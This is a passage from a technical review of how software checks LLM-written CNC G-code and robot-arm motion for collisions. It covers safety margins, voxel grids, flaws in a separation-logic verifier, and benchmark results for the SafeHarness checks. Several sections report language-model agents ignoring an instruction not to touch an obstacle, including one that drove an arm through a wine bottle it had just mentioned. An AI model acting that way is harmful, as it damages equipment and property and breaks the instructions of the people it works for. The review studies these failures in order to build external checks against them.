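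Rounding can reduce the clearance on this side of the clamp by almost one cell, while increasing it on the far side. Diagonal moves can lose about another half cell of clearance, because Lee uses Bresenham's algorithm to approximate a sloping line with a staircase of cells. A reasonable rule is therefore to convert the error bound to cells, round up and add two. For 0.3 mm on a 0.1 mm grid, that gives 5 cells, or 6 if the software uses the strict definition.

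Smaller cells waste less of the margin but need far more memory. A workspace of 500 × 400 × 300 mm contains 60 million cells at 1 mm and 60 billion at 0.1 mm.

### Cube or ball

A cube that extends ε along each axis reaches ε√3 at its corners, or 3.5 mm for a 2.0 mm margin, while a ball of radius ε reaches the same distance in every direction. Both require the same clearance beside the clamp's flat face, because that face is perpendicular to the Y axis. The cube requires 2.8 mm beside a vertical face at 45° to the X and Y axes, and the ball requires 2.0 mm.

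Whether to enlarge by a ball or a cube depends on how the error is specified. If each axis can be wrong by up to 0.3 mm independently, the worst combined error is 0.3 × √3 = 0.52 mm, towards a corner of the cube, so a ball of radius 0.3 mm is too small. If 0.3 mm is the largest total distance, as in this report's definition of the error bound, the ball is enough and the cube is larger than necessary at the corners. A box with unequal sides can fit better than either, for example when a clamp's height is known accurately but its position on the table is not.

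### How large the margin should be

Lee leaves the choice of ε to the user, who has to derive it from an error budget like the one for the clamp. The 2.0 mm in Lee's example is nearly seven times that budget's worst case of 0.3 mm. The extra 1.7 mm covers some mistakes outside the budget, but it also rules out safe paths.

One value of ε rarely suits a whole program. Corner rounding is negligible on a slow cut, but the small mill modelled earlier missed a right-angled corner by 10 mm on a rapid. Lee's method of sweeping the tool through a whole box doesn't cover this error. For a rapid along X followed by one along Y, each box collapses to a straight line, and the rounded corner lies outside both. The programmer would need a much larger ε for such moves or a command that makes the machine stop exactly at the corner.

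### Writing the margin into the prompt

A checker with a safety margin rejects paths that run too close to an obstacle after the model has written them. Lee also proposes enlarging the obstacles in the prompt, so that the model's first draft is more likely to pass. Software reads the clamps' dimensions from the CAD file, adds the margin ε, and gives the model the enlarged dimensions.

For the clamp at Y = 50.0, the prompt would put the face at Y = 48.0. A model that subtracts the cutter's radius but adds nothing for error would then write Y43.0. Leaving out that allowance is the most likely cause of narrow gaps, as described in the previous section, but here the cutter would still pass 2.0 mm from the real clamp. A path can safely follow the edge of an enlarged obstacle as long as ε covers the real error.

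The model still has to get the rest of the geometry right. If it leaves out the cutter's radius and writes Y48.0, the cutter will overlap the real clamp by 3 mm. The model also may not follow the figures in its prompt, so the method still needs a checker to verify the path. Lee reports no test of how closely models follow enlarged dimensions.

The way software represents an obstacle can add a lot to the margin. In Lee's example, the prompt represents a cylinder of radius 20 mm as a box. With a 2.0 mm margin, the box is 44 mm wide and its corners are 31.1 mm from the cylinder's axis, so the path must avoid some points that are 11 mm from the cylinder's surface.

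More seriously, the published script records a cylinder's radius and centre but not whether the surface is the outside of a post or the inside of a hole. The margin must increase the radius of a post but reduce the radius of a hole that the tool has to enter. Adding 2 mm to the hole's radius would mark solid metal as free space in the model's input.

### Adding the margin twice

If the obstacles in the checker's map are already enlarged by ε and the checker also enlarges the tool by ε, a path needs a clearance of 2ε. Lee's generation paper is inconsistent about which dimensions the checker uses. In one passage, the enlarged dimensions go into both the prompt and the checker's map. In another, the checker gets the raw dimensions, and Lee's verification paper also builds its map from raw dimensions.

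Under the first reading, the prompt lists a clamp at Y = 48.0 and the model writes Y43.0. The checker extends the footprint to Y = 50.0, finds that it overlaps the enlarged clamp by 2 mm, and rejects the path even though it followed the prompt. To pass, the cutter's centre would have to stay at Y = 41.0 or below. Adding the margin twice is safe, but it defeats the purpose of putting it in the prompt, which was to reduce the number of rejected drafts.

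The second reading is probably the intended one. Under it, the prompt and the checker use the same 2.0 mm margin, but a path exactly on the limit still fails. On a grid of 0.1 mm cells, Y43.0 puts the edge of the footprint in cell 430 + 50 + 20 = 500, which is also the clamp's first cell. Making the prompt's margin a few tenths of a millimetre larger than the checker's would prevent these needless rejections.

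Enlarging both the tool and the obstacle is correct if each enlargement covers a different error, because Minkowski sums of cubes add exactly. For example, a 0.1 mm cube plus a 0.2 mm cube is a 0.3 mm cube. In the clamp's error budget, 0.2 mm came from the clamp's position and 0.1 mm from everything else. One could therefore enlarge the clamp by 0.2 mm and the tool by 0.1 mm, and the total would match the 0.3 mm error bound.

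### When the margin closes the route

To pass between two clamps, a tool needs a gap at least as wide as its diameter plus twice the safety margin ε. For a 10 mm cutter, the gap must be at least 10.6 mm with a 0.3 mm margin, 14 mm with a 2.0 mm margin, and 18 mm if someone has added the 2.0 mm margin twice. If the gap is 12 mm, a checker set to a 2.0 mm margin will reject every path through it, however many times the model tries again.

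*FlexPath* (Kim, Schönbrod and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the obstacles on computer-generated maps of 64 × 64 cells and measured how many maps still had a route from start to goal. When paths had to stay 2 cells away from obstacles, which leaves one free cell in between, 54.45 per cent of the maps still had a route. At 3 cells, 12.67 per cent did. A distance of 2 cells closes every passage less than three cells wide, and a distance of 3 cells closes every passage less than five cells wide.

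The percentages from these maps illustrate that a slightly larger margin can remove most of the routes in a tight space. They are a poor guide to a milling table with three clamps, because the maps are crowded and their cells have no physical size. When a larger margin blocks routes on a real machine, someone can move a clamp, choose a thinner cutter or measure the set-up more accurately. Probing the clamp reduced the worst-case error in the earlier budget from 0.3 to 0.15 mm, so a 10 mm cutter would need a gap of 10.3 mm instead of 10.6 mm.

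### Hard margins and graded costs

Instead of enforcing a fixed limit, a planner can allow paths close to an obstacle but penalize them. Kim and colleagues compared a hard margin with two planners that do this. One was a classical search with the penalty added. The other was FlexPath, in which a neural network marks the promising cells and a classical search then finds the path. The results are for a required distance of 2 cells.

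| Planner | Maps where full clearance is possible: share of paths that kept it | Other maps: average share of each path at the required distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard margin | 100% | No path returned |
| Classical search with penalty | 83.6% | 94.6% |
| FlexPath | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The graded planners always return a path, but they sometimes break the clearance requirement when they could have met it. The classical search did so on about one map in six, partly because Kim and colleagues set it up to find a path quickly, not necessarily the best one. A search that minimized path length plus penalties would keep the full distance wherever a suitable route existed, provided the penalty for each cell inside the safety margin was larger than the length of any possible detour. FlexPath's advantage shrank on unfamiliar maps from another source, where the classical search kept the full distance more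 often.

If the penalty for being near obstacles is small, a planner may pass close to one even in open space. *VikPath* (Wang, Xu and Al Faruque, 2026) uses such a penalty, based on a network trained to give each cell a score from 0 to 1 that rises near obstacles. The planner looks for the path with the lowest total, where each step adds 1, plus 0.5 times the score of the next cell, plus 0.2 times the angle of any turn in radians.

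Suppose a straight path runs right beside an obstacle, where each cell has a score of 1, and the cells in the next row have a score of 0. Moving over by one row and back adds two steps and four right-angled turns, which add 2 + 4 × 0.2 × 1.57 = 3.26 to the total the planner minimizes. Each cell avoided subtracts 0.5, so the detour lowers the total only if it avoids at least seven cells. The planner would go straight past a shorter obstacle, even with plenty of open space on the other side of the path.

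For a machine tool, the figures for the maps without full clearance are less reassuring than they look, because a path that keeps its distance over 95 per cent of its length can still hit something in the other 5 per cent. A sensible combination is a hard margin at the error bound and, beyond it, a penalty that rises as the path gets closer to the obstacle. For the clamp, the planner would never go closer than 0.3 mm, and the penalty would apply below 2.0 mm, so the planner could come close in a tight gap but would stay well away elsewhere.

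### Smoothing can use up the margin

Planners often produce paths with sharp corners, which many systems then smooth. Wang and colleagues warn that smoothing can bring a path closer to obstacles, and that the path may need to be checked again.

Suppose the 5 mm radius cutter goes around the square corner of a clamp with a 2.0 mm margin, so its centre runs 7 mm from each face and turns 90°. Smoothing replaces the corner in the cutter's path with a parabola (a quadratic Bézier curve) that starts and ends the same distance either side of it.

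| Curve starts before the turn | Smallest gap between cutter and clamp |
|---|---|
| 7 mm | 2.0 mm |
| 12 mm | 0.7 mm |
| 20 mm | none; the cutter overlaps the clamp by 2.2 mm |

The planned path was the same in all three cases and would have passed the check, so the check has to be run after smoothing, on the path the machine will receive, with the full margin. If the controller also rounds corners, the error bound has to include its tolerance. LinuxCNC's G64 P0.05, for example, adds 0.05 mm.

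Wang and colleagues avoid separate smoothing by penalizing turns during the search. In their tests, this made the paths smoother and raised two measures of distance from obstacles by 6 and 7 per cent on average. One measure is a total over the path and the other is an average, so neither measures the smallest distance between the path and an obstacle.

### Objects the machine has to touch

Using the same margin for every object would make many jobs impossible. A gripper, for example, has to touch the cup it picks up. In Lee's system the margin ε is added to the tool, so it is the same for every fixture. If a part stands 1 mm above the jaws of a vice and the last cut runs along its lower edge, a 2.0 mm margin rules out the cut.

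Enlarging the tool keeps the same distance from every object, while enlarging the obstacles lets each object have its own margin. For example, a vice measured with a probe might get 0.5 mm and a clamp placed by hand 2.0 mm.

Kim and colleagues tested a version of this in which paths had to stay 2 cells from ordinary obstacles and 4 cells from dangerous ones. A network trained on both distances kept fully clear of the dangerous obstacles in 68.4 per cent of the maps where this was possible. A network trained to stay 2 cells from everything did so in 14.3 per cent. The classical search did so in 66.0 per cent without distinguishing the two kinds of obstacle, but examined more than twice as many cells.

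The right margin can also change during a task. While a robot arm crosses a table, the cup it will pick up is an obstacle and needs a full margin. Over the last few centimetres of the approach, the margin between the fingers and the cup has to fall to zero, while the margins around the neighbouring glasses stay in place. Once the hand has closed, the cup moves with it, so the checker has to add the cup to the shape of the tool and enlarge the two together.

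## Checking CNC programs before they reach the machine

A safety margin protects a clamp only if software applies it to the finished program. Two systems are designed to check G-code from language models. GLLM compares the program's path with one the user has described, while Lee's proposed verifier works out which parts of the workspace the tool would enter.

### Comparing the path with a reference

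GLLM, by Abdelaal and colleagues, starts from the user's description of the job. Its fine-tuned StarCoder-3B model extracts details such as the depth of cut, the starting point and the intended path. The system prompts the user for anything missing, and the user approves a 2D plot of the path. A retrieval step can add passages from machine manuals and G-code references to the prompt. The model then drafts the program, and a series of checks sends errors back until the draft passes or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

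Most of the checks concern individual commands. The software rejects commands, such as G022, that aren't on its list, and flags lines that come after M30, which ends the program. It also flags sideways moves below a safe height during drilling, and rapid moves while the tool is cutting. It uses earlier commands, such as those that start the spindle, to infer whether the tool is cutting. It has no map of the clamps, so a rapid move through a clamp can pass the checks.

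The final check uses the Hausdorff distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of points are. For paths A and B,

H(A, B) = max{ h(A, B), h(B, A) }, where h(A, B) = max over a in A of (min over b in B of ‖a − b‖).

H is the largest distance from any point in either set, A or B, to the nearest point in the other. GLLM accepts the program if H is within a tolerance chosen for the accuracy the job requires.

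A small Hausdorff distance makes a program safe only if the reference path has clearance to spare. Every point of the new path lies within H of some point of the reference path. The tool there is a copy of the tool on the reference path, shifted by at most H, so it can be at most H closer to an obstacle. If the reference path has clearance c_ref, the new path's clearance therefore satisfies

c ≥ c_ref − H.

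To keep the clearance c at or above the error bound e, the tolerance on Hausdorff distance from the reference path must be no larger than c_ref − e, where c_ref is the reference path's clearance. If the reference path runs at Y = 43.0, 2.0 mm from the clamp, and the error bound is 0.3 mm, the limit is 1.7 mm. A tolerance of 2.0 mm would accept the cut at Y = 44.9, which is 1.9 mm from the reference but only 0.1 mm from the clamp. If the reference runs at Y = 44.9, a perfect copy has a Hausdorff distance of zero but still has less clearance than the error bound.

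This guarantee also requires the comparison to cover the whole path in three dimensions. GLLM's published algorithm uses only X and Y, so a program that does not lift the tool over a clamp scores the same as one that does. The algorithm also appears to compare only the programmed points, not the lines between them. Suppose the reference path goes round a square, through (0, 0), (80, 0), (80, 80) and (0, 80). A program that goes through (0, 0), (80, 80), (80, 0) and (0, 80), in that order, has the same points, so its distance from the reference is zero. But its first cut runs diagonally across the middle of the square, where there may be a clamp.

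Abdelaal and colleagues tested four models on six simple jobs, such as milling a hexagon or drilling a grid of holes, with five runs of each. Given the job details in a structured form, StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B succeeded every time. With plain descriptions they succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, and retrieval lowered the success rate of all four models. A run counted as a success if the program passed GLLM's own checks, so the results don't show whether the checks would accept dangerous programs.

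### How Lee's verifier works

Lee's verifier includes a map of the workspace, which GLLM lacks. The map labels each cell as Tool, Environment (the clamps and the machine), Stock or Empty. A parser turns each command into a set of cells, and a prover decides whether the tool may enter them.

The rules come from separation logic, which John Reynolds and Peter O'Hearn pioneered for reasoning about computer memory. Its main operator is the separating conjunction, written P * Q, which holds if memory can be divided into two parts with no address in common, so that P is true of one part and Q of the other. Lee uses cells in place of addresses, so "cell 8 is Tool * cell 8 is Environment" is a contradiction, because cell 8 can't be in both parts. Lee calls such a conflict a spatial data race, after the programming error in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once.

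Each command has a condition that must hold before the move and an update that follows it. V is the set of cells the tool sweeps through.

| Command | Condition | Update |
|---|---|---|
| G00 (rapid) | V contains no Environment and no Stock | The cells where the tool ends up become Tool, and the rest of V becomes Empty |
| G01 (cut) | V contains no Environment | The same, which removes any Stock in V |

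The box that Lee uses for a rapid covers every route the machine might take between the start and the target, but it also makes the prover reject some safe moves. For example, a clamp could occupy X = 10 to 20 and Y = 30 to 40 during the earlier rapid from X0 Y0 to X100 Y40. A cutter with a 5 mm radius would miss the clamp by at least 2 mm, whether it went straight to the target or both axes ran at equal speed until Y arrived. The prover would still reject the move because the clamp is inside the box. Lee's description of the feedback as "zero-false-positive" is therefore true only of overlaps on the map, not of real collisions.

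Separation logic also has a frame rule, which lets the prover ignore every cell that a move doesn't claim. In principle, this saves work when someone relocates a clamp, because only the moves that enter the clamp's new cells can become unsafe and the other proofs still hold.

### A clamp on a line of cells

Lee illustrates the rules with a single row of cells numbered 0 to 10 as the workspace. The tool fills one cell and starts at 0. The stock is in cells 4 to 6, a clamp is in cells 8 and 9, and the other cells are empty.

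| Command | Cells the tool enters | What they contain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G00 X3 | 1, 2, 3 | Empty | Approved |
| G01 X6 | 4, 5, 6 | Stock | Approved, and the cells become Empty |
| G00 X9 | 7, 8, 9 | Empty, then the clamp | Rejected |

The prover has to process the commands in order, because each cut changes the map. If the second command were G00 X6, the prover would reject it because it would drive the tool into metal at full speed.

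The example has no safety margin. If the last command were G00 X7, the prover would approve it and the tool would stop in the cell next to the clamp. With a margin of one cell on each side, the same move also needs cell 8 to be free, so the prover rejects it because the clamp is there. The prover would also reject G00 X3, because cell 4 is stock, so the rapid move has to stop at X2 and the cut has to start from there.

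### From a failed proof to a new draft

When a move conflicts with the map, the prover finds the smallest box that contains all the shared cells and puts the box's limits into a message for the model. One of Lee's sample messages contains the line number (N045), the limits of the conflict (X 45 to 55, Y 45 to 55, Z −10 to 0) and an instruction to rewrite lines N040 to N050. This is far shorter than a list of thousands of cells and more informative than "collision detected".

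The box can still mislead the model. If one long cut hits a clamp at X = 10 and another at X = 70, a single box covers everything between them, including free space the tool may need. The box can also be much smaller than the obstacle, because it covers only the part that the tool entered. A model that moves the path just past the far side of the box may put it deeper into the clamp. The box's limits are cell numbers, so the software has to convert them to millimetres before the model reads them. On a grid of 0.1 mm cells, "Y 500 to 505" means roughly 50.0 to 50.5 mm. Lee's formula gives no box for a rapid that hits only stock, because it looks only for overlap with the environment.

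There is no evidence yet that the repair loop converges or that the verifier performs well on real programs. Lee writes that the model "rapidly converges on a safe solution" but reports no test of this. A new draft may avoid one clamp and hit another, and no draft can pass if the margin blocks the only route. Lee's loop ends only when the prover finds a proof, so a working version would need a limit on attempts, as GLLM has, and a way to report failure. Lee calls experimental validation "an ongoing effort" and plans to compare the method with commercial simulators on industrial programs.

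Lee's rules handle only variable assignments, G00 and G01, but real programs also contain arcs and drilling cycles. Software can replace an arc with short straight lines. *MillBill* does this in its simulator and keeps each line within 0.01 mm of the arc, so a quarter circle with a 50 mm radius takes 40 lines.

Formal analysis of real G-code is possible, at least for 3D printing. *Formalizing Linear Motion G-code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (He, Nandi and Pai, 2025) gives a mathematical meaning to programs made of straight moves and presents GlitchFinder, a tool that compares what different programs would print. He, Nandi and Pai used it on real-world models to test popular slicers, the programs that turn a 3D model into printing paths. Comparing printed results is a different problem from finding collisions with clamps.

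### Cells that the line skips

The prover's approval means little if the parser leaves out cells that the real tool enters. Bresenham's algorithm, which Lee's parser uses for G01 moves, was originally a method for drawing lines on a plotter. It takes one step at a time along the longest axis and picks the nearest cell at each step. From the centre of cell (0, 0) to the centre of cell (5, 2), it picks six cells:

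(0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 2), (5, 2)

The straight line between those centres also crosses (1, 1) and (4, 1). If a thin obstacle filled either cell, a tool one cell wide would hit it after the prover had approved the move. Figueiredo and Reveillès point out that in three dimensions, a line built from two two-dimensional Bresenham lines does not always consist of the cells closest to the true line.

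*A Fast Voxel Traversal Algorithm for Ray Tracing* (Amanatides and Woo, 1987) describes a better method, designed to find every cell that a ray of light crosses in a computer-generated scene. The algorithm tracks the distance along the line to the next cell boundary in each direction and always crosses the nearest one. On the line above, it visits all eight cells. In three dimensions, each step takes two comparisons and one addition, so speed is no reason to prefer Bresenham's algorithm here.

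Skipped cells matter less for a wide cutter, because the cutter's width covers most of them, leaving an error of up to about one cell at the edge of the swept strip. Every skipped cell touches one that the algorithm picked, so a margin of one cell closes the gaps, but that margin cannot also cover the machine's errors. On a grid of 0.1 mm cells, the margin is as wide as the whole gap between the cutter and the clamp at Y = 44.9.

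### Metal recorded as air

The verifier in Lee's paper on generating G-code has a more serious flaw, the same one as in the previous section's slot example. It removes metal from its map using the enlarged footprint, so it can even allow a rapid move straight into metal.

Suppose a 10 mm cutter with a 2 mm margin mills two parallel slots, along Y = 20 and Y = 33.

| | First slot | Second slot | Wall between them |
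|---|---|---|---|
| Real part | Y = 15 to 25 | Y = 28 to 38 | 3 mm thick |
| Lee's map | Y = 13 to 27 | Y = 26 to 40 | None |

If the program then includes a rapid move from Y = 20 to Y = 33 without lifting the tool, the enlarged footprint covers Y = 13 to 40. The map shows that whole range as empty, so the prover passes the move, and the cutter hits the wall at full speed. With a margin of ε, any wall up to 2ε thick can disappear from the map.

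Removing metal with the cutter's real footprint would correct this, but the prover would then reject a rapid move straight up out of a slot, which is a normal way to end a cut. The slot's walls touch the cutter on both sides, so the enlarged footprint always overlaps metal. The program would have to leave the slot with a slower G01 move, or the verifier would need a smaller margin for stock than for clamps.

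The label Tool also doesn't distinguish the cutting edges from the holder. For example, if a cutter that sticks out 30 mm from its holder cuts a slot 40 mm deep and 10 mm wide, the underside of the holder ends up 10 mm below the top of the part. On a real machine, a holder with a 20 mm radius would crash into the part because it is wider than the slot. If the tool's shape in the map includes the holder, the verifier allows the move under the G01 rule and marks the surrounding metal as cut away. If the shape leaves the holder out, the verifier never checks the holder. Giving the holder its own label and allowing it to enter only empty cells would solve this.

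Because of these flaws, a program approved under the published rules may be unsafe, even if the map matches the real workspace exactly. A programmer could correct all of the flaws, and none of them comes from separation logic itself.

### Simulation in CAM software

Machine shops already use simulation to look for collisions. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the CAM modules in mainstream design software generate toolpaths and simulate them, checking for collisions and estimating how much metal is removed. Lee argues that simulation offers high confidence but not proof. But a simulator that computes the swept volume exactly also gives a definite answer for a given program and map, and Lee's proof likewise applies to only one program and one map.

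*MillBill* shows how exact such a calculation can be. For a flat-ended cutter of radius R, its simulator treats a point p as cut away if, at some moment t of a move,

d(t) ≤ R and p_z ≥ c_z(t),

where d(t) is the horizontal distance from p to the cutter's axis, p_z is the height of the point and c_z(t) is the height of the cutter's tip. Solving a quadratic equation gives the part of the move during which the first condition holds, so the simulator doesn't need a grid and can't skip a cell. It treats rapids as cuts, so a rapid through the finished part shows up as damage. A separate check flags rapids below the top of the stock.

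The simulation leaves out clamps, but the same test would work for them. It would take points on the clamp's surface and enlarge the cutter's radius by the 0.3 mm error bound, from 5.0 to 5.3 mm. At Y = 44.9, the cutter's axis is 5.1 mm from the clamp, so the enlarged cutter touches it and the simulator would report a near miss. At Y = 43.0, the distance is 7.0 mm and the path passes the test. Some commercial simulators, such as VERICUT, offer a near-miss limit of this kind, which helps only if the user sets it to at least the error bound.

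CAM software often checks its own internal toolpath, before the post-processor turns it into G-code. Only a check of the final G-code file would catch a problem introduced in that conversion. MillBill, for example, rewrites some drilling-type cycles in the generic output of FreeCAD, the open-source program it uses, because its developers found them unsafe. When a language model writes the G-code directly, the final file is the only version to check.

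### Checks at the machine

A program file doesn't contain the work offset or the clamp's actual position. The table compares how well different checks would catch three faults: the 0.1 mm gap at Y = 44.9, a work offset that shifts the same cut 5 mm towards the clamp, and a clamp bolted down 5 mm closer to the path than the drawing shows.

| Check | 0.1 mm gap | Wrong offset | Misplaced clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
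| Simulation with a 0.3 mm near-miss limit | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Collision monitoring with a 3D model | Caught if its limit is above 0.1 mm | Caught if the modelled clamp is at its real place on the machine | Missed |
| Load monitoring | Only after contact | Only after contact | Only after contact |
| Slow dry run with the clamps in place | Probably missed | Probably caught | Probably caught |
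| Vision-language check of the display | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Some controllers hold a three-dimensional model of the machine, the tool and the fixtures, and stop the axes before any of these collide. They use the offsets and tool lengths active at the time, which a simulation on an office computer may not have. The controller has to look ahead because the axes need room to stop. The small mill modelled earlier needs only 0.025 mm to stop from 300 mm/min, but 28 mm from a rapid at 10,000 mm/min. Simpler systems monitor the load on the motors, which rises only once the tool has hit something, so they limit the damage from a crash but don't prevent the crash.

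In a dry run, the operator runs the program without cutting, either with no part in the machine or with the tool raised above it, and usually slows the rapid moves. This is a good way to find a missing lift or a large offset error, but a raised tool may pass over a clamp that it would hit at its real height. A dry run is also a poor test of narrow gaps, because few people can judge a tenth of a millimetre beside a moving tool and no cutting force bends the cutter.

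Slowing the rapids also makes the path more accurate than it will be in production. At a quarter of the speed, the 10 mm rounding error at a right-angled corner shrinks to about 0.6 mm. A rapid that clears a clamp in the dry run could therefore cut the corner at full speed and hit the clamp.

Another proposal is to have a vision-language model compare the program with the machine's display. In *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining*, Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen (2025) gave GPT-4.1 short programs and screenshots from a lathe's controller. The model had to judge whether the code was valid and read three indicator lights. One shows whether the collet, which grips the workpiece, has closed, and the other two show whether the X and Z axes have found their reference positions. These states matter for clearance because an axis's coordinates are unreliable until it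 has found its reference position.

The test had 16 cases. The table gives the number that GPT-4.1 judged correctly.

| Prompt | Code validity | Collet light | X light | Z light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full screenshot only | 14 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| With seven worked examples | 15 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| With examples and a close-up of the lights | 15 | 8 | 15 | 12 |

The collet was closed in nine of the cases, so the model would have done better with the examples by always answering "closed". Newer models would probably read the lights more reliably. But the controller already stores these states, and other software could read them without interpreting a picture. The method also doesn't compute geometry, so even perfect answers wouldn't give the distance to a clamp.

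### Letting CAM software compute the coordinates

A developer can prevent a language model from writing coordinates at all, instead of checking the ones it writes. In *MillBill*, the model revises a standard machining plan, and software called a CAM kernel computes the toolpaths. The model can choose only from a library of 75 cutters, and the software limits its speeds and feed rates to what the machine allows. After a simulated cut, the model can propose changes only from a fixed list, such as a different cutter or a finishing allowance of up to 1 mm. The system makes at most three attempts and keeps the best, ranking them by number of safety issues, then damage to the part, then accuracy.

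When Qwen3.8-27B wrote its own geometry code, an average of 7.9 per cent of the part's surface ended up within 0.1 mm of the design, counting only the 82 parts that the software could score. The uncut blocks of metal would have scored 10.6 per cent. Inside MillBill, the same model reached 97.4 per cent across all 100 parts.

Nearly all of this improvement came from the geometric software. The standard plan scored 97.0 per cent without a language model. Adding the model brought a small gain, reducing the area that the tool cut too deeply from 0.77 to 0.54 per cent of the surface. When the tolerance was tightened to 0.05 mm, the GPT-6 Astra agent that wrote its own code scored slightly higher than MillBill, at 90.2 per cent against 89.3.

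A CAM kernel would help with clearance mainly because a programmer could set the margin once and the kernel would apply it to every path it computes. MillBill's roughing paths already keep the cutter's centre outside a copy of the part enlarged by the cutter's radius. MillBill doesn't do the same for clamps, but it could keep the cutter away from them by enlarging them by the radius plus the margin. Its results are good evidence that a CAM kernel makes more accurate parts than most models do on their own, but they don't show how well it would avoid clamps.

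This approach also takes more preparation than asking a language model for G-code, because someone has to supply a CAD model of the part, and avoiding the clamps would require CAD models of those too. For a quick job, such as drilling four holes in a plate, a user may prefer to describe the work in a sentence and check the resulting program.

Even when the model doesn't write coordinates, it can cause a collision through its choice of tool. In the earlier example, the holder cleared a 27 mm clamp by 1 mm with 30 mm of cutter sticking out. If the model chose a cutter that sticks out only 25 mm, the holder would sit 5 mm lower and hit the clamp, even though the cutter's tip would follow the same path. MillBill's planning step tests whether the holder has room above nearby parts of the workpiece, but the test can accept places where the holder would collide, and it ignores clamps. A program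 from a CAM kernel therefore still needs a collision check that includes the holder and the fixtures, repeated whenever the model changes a tool.

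## Checking and correcting robot motion

Software can check a whole G-code file before the machine starts. A robot's motion is harder to check in advance because the robot often has to find obstacles with its cameras, and the language model may write each command only after receiving the result of the last one. The checks therefore have to run during the job, either on each route before the arm starts to follow it or on each command before the arm carries it out.

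### A test with one object to avoid

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called SafeLIBERO. A simulated Franka Panda arm does ordinary tasks, such as putting a bowl on top of a cabinet, with one extra object in the scene that it must not disturb. Each of the 16 tasks has two versions, one with this obstacle close to the object the arm has to pick up and one with it blocking the natural path of the movement.

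Xu and colleagues tested coding agents on these 32 scenarios, with ten runs of each. The obstacle might be a wine bottle, a mug or a moka pot, and the prompt told the agent not to touch it. An agent that used GPT-6 Astra and a library of skills from earlier tasks left the obstacle undisturbed in only 34.4 per cent of runs.

The benchmark counts an obstacle as disturbed if it moves by more than 1 mm at any point. Like other collision counts, this measure does not record near misses. It also does not record contact that leaves the obstacle in place, such as a gripper brushing a heavy box.

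### Planning a route, checking it and then moving

Xu and colleagues' system, SafeHarness, adds two checks to the agent. It divides a task into phases wherever the gripper picks up or puts down an object, and plans each phase separately. For example, putting a carton of juice in a basket takes one phase to reach the carton and another to carry it to the basket.

1. An image-segmentation model draws boxes around the target and the obstacle.
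2. The agent proposes a route as a list of waypoints that ends just above the target.
3. Software outside the language model rejects the route if the gripper would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The agent then proposes another.
4. The arm follows an approved route one segment at a time, and the software repeats the check before each segment. If the gripper stalls more than 3 cm short of a waypoint, the agent plans a new route from there.

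When the gripper is holding something, the check covers that object too, which is why planning starts again after each grasp.

A gripper can't stay 12 cm to the side of a bottle while picking up the carton next to it, so SafeHarness uses a different rule for the last part of the movement. If the gripper would come within 2 cm of the obstacle at the target, SafeHarness chooses the approach direction farthest from the obstacle. If no direction is clear, it turns the gripper so that the fingers open alongside the obstacle instead of towards it. A separately trained vision-language-action model takes over only within 3 cm of the target.

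Xu and colleagues don't say whether the 12 cm limit is measured from the gripper's surface or its centre. If it is measured from the surface, it is generous, since the half-degree camera error in an earlier example misplaced an object by only 7 mm. But Hu and colleagues model the hand in the same benchmark as an ellipsoid that extends 12 cm from its centre in the widest direction, so a limit measured from the centre would leave no clearance on that side.

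### How much each check helped

The table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra over all 320 runs.

| Agent | Completed the task | Left the obstacle undisturbed | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
| With skills | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| With skills and contact check | 56.9% | 49.4% | 39.4% |
| With skills and route check | 74.4% | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| With skills and both checks (SafeHarness) | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

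The model alone looks fairly safe in the middle column, partly because some of its runs failed before the arm reached the obstacle. In the last column, which is a better guide, the agent with skills but no checks did the job safely in fewer than one in five runs, and with both checks in nearly four in five.

The route check helped more than the contact check, even when the obstacle stood beside the target. In those scenarios, the route check raised the share of undisturbed obstacles from 19.4 to 72.5 per cent, while the contact check raised it to 45.0 per cent. Xu and colleagues explain that the agent's usual grasps often avoid a neighbouring object anyway, but a tall object sweeps through the surrounding space as soon as the arm lifts it.

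Using a newer language model did not solve the problem. With skills but no checks, the newer GPT-6 Astra left the obstacle undisturbed less often than GPT-5.5, which did so in 43.8 per cent of runs. With both checks, GPT-6 Astra left it undisturbed in 91.9 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in 86.9 per cent.

These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement comes from rejecting bad routes, because the route check also gives the agent boxes around the objects, has it plan in waypoints and lets it try again. Testing an agent that has the boxes and waypoints but whose routes are never rejected would separate the effect of the added information from the effect of the checking.

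SafeHarness still disturbed the obstacle in 26 of the 320 runs. Xu and colleagues don't break these down by cause, but several features of the design could be responsible. The check covers the gripper and its load but not the forearm or elbow, the boxes depend on what the cameras can see, and a learned policy makes the final grasp.

Xu and colleagues also tested SafeHarness on a real six-jointed arm, with GPT-5.5 as the language model. The arm had to move a can or a bottle to a plate, with one obstacle beside the object and another on the way. SafeHarness avoided the obstacles in 33 of 40 trials and completed the task in 26. Without the checks, the same language model avoided the obstacles in 18 trials and completed the task in 11.

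### Why the instruction wasn't enough

Xu and colleagues offer two reasons why the agent did not follow an instruction it had evidently read. One, described earlier, is that it replays stored skills without adapting them to the obstacle. The other is that the conversation is long. A run takes hundreds of steps, and each adds text or pictures. By the time the arm nears the obstacle, the conversation holds tens of thousands of tokens, and the instruction not to touch the obstacle is close to the beginning. SafeHarness stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation, so the check works however long the run has lasted. It also limits how often the agent can view the picture of the route, so that copies don't fill the conversation.

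The experiments support the first reason better than the second. Adding skills lowered the share of obstacles that GPT-6 Astra left undisturbed, whereas no experiment varied the length of the conversation. The agent that sent the arm through a wine bottle had just mentioned the bottle in its reasoning, so it had not forgotten it. A simple test would be to repeat the instruction before every movement, which should make collisions much rarer if length is the cause.

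### Limiting how fast the robot can approach

SafeHarness decides whether a whole route is acceptable. A safety filter works at a smaller scale, by adjusting each command during the motion. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. At every step, the filter chooses the command u that is closest to the original command and keeps h from falling too fast:

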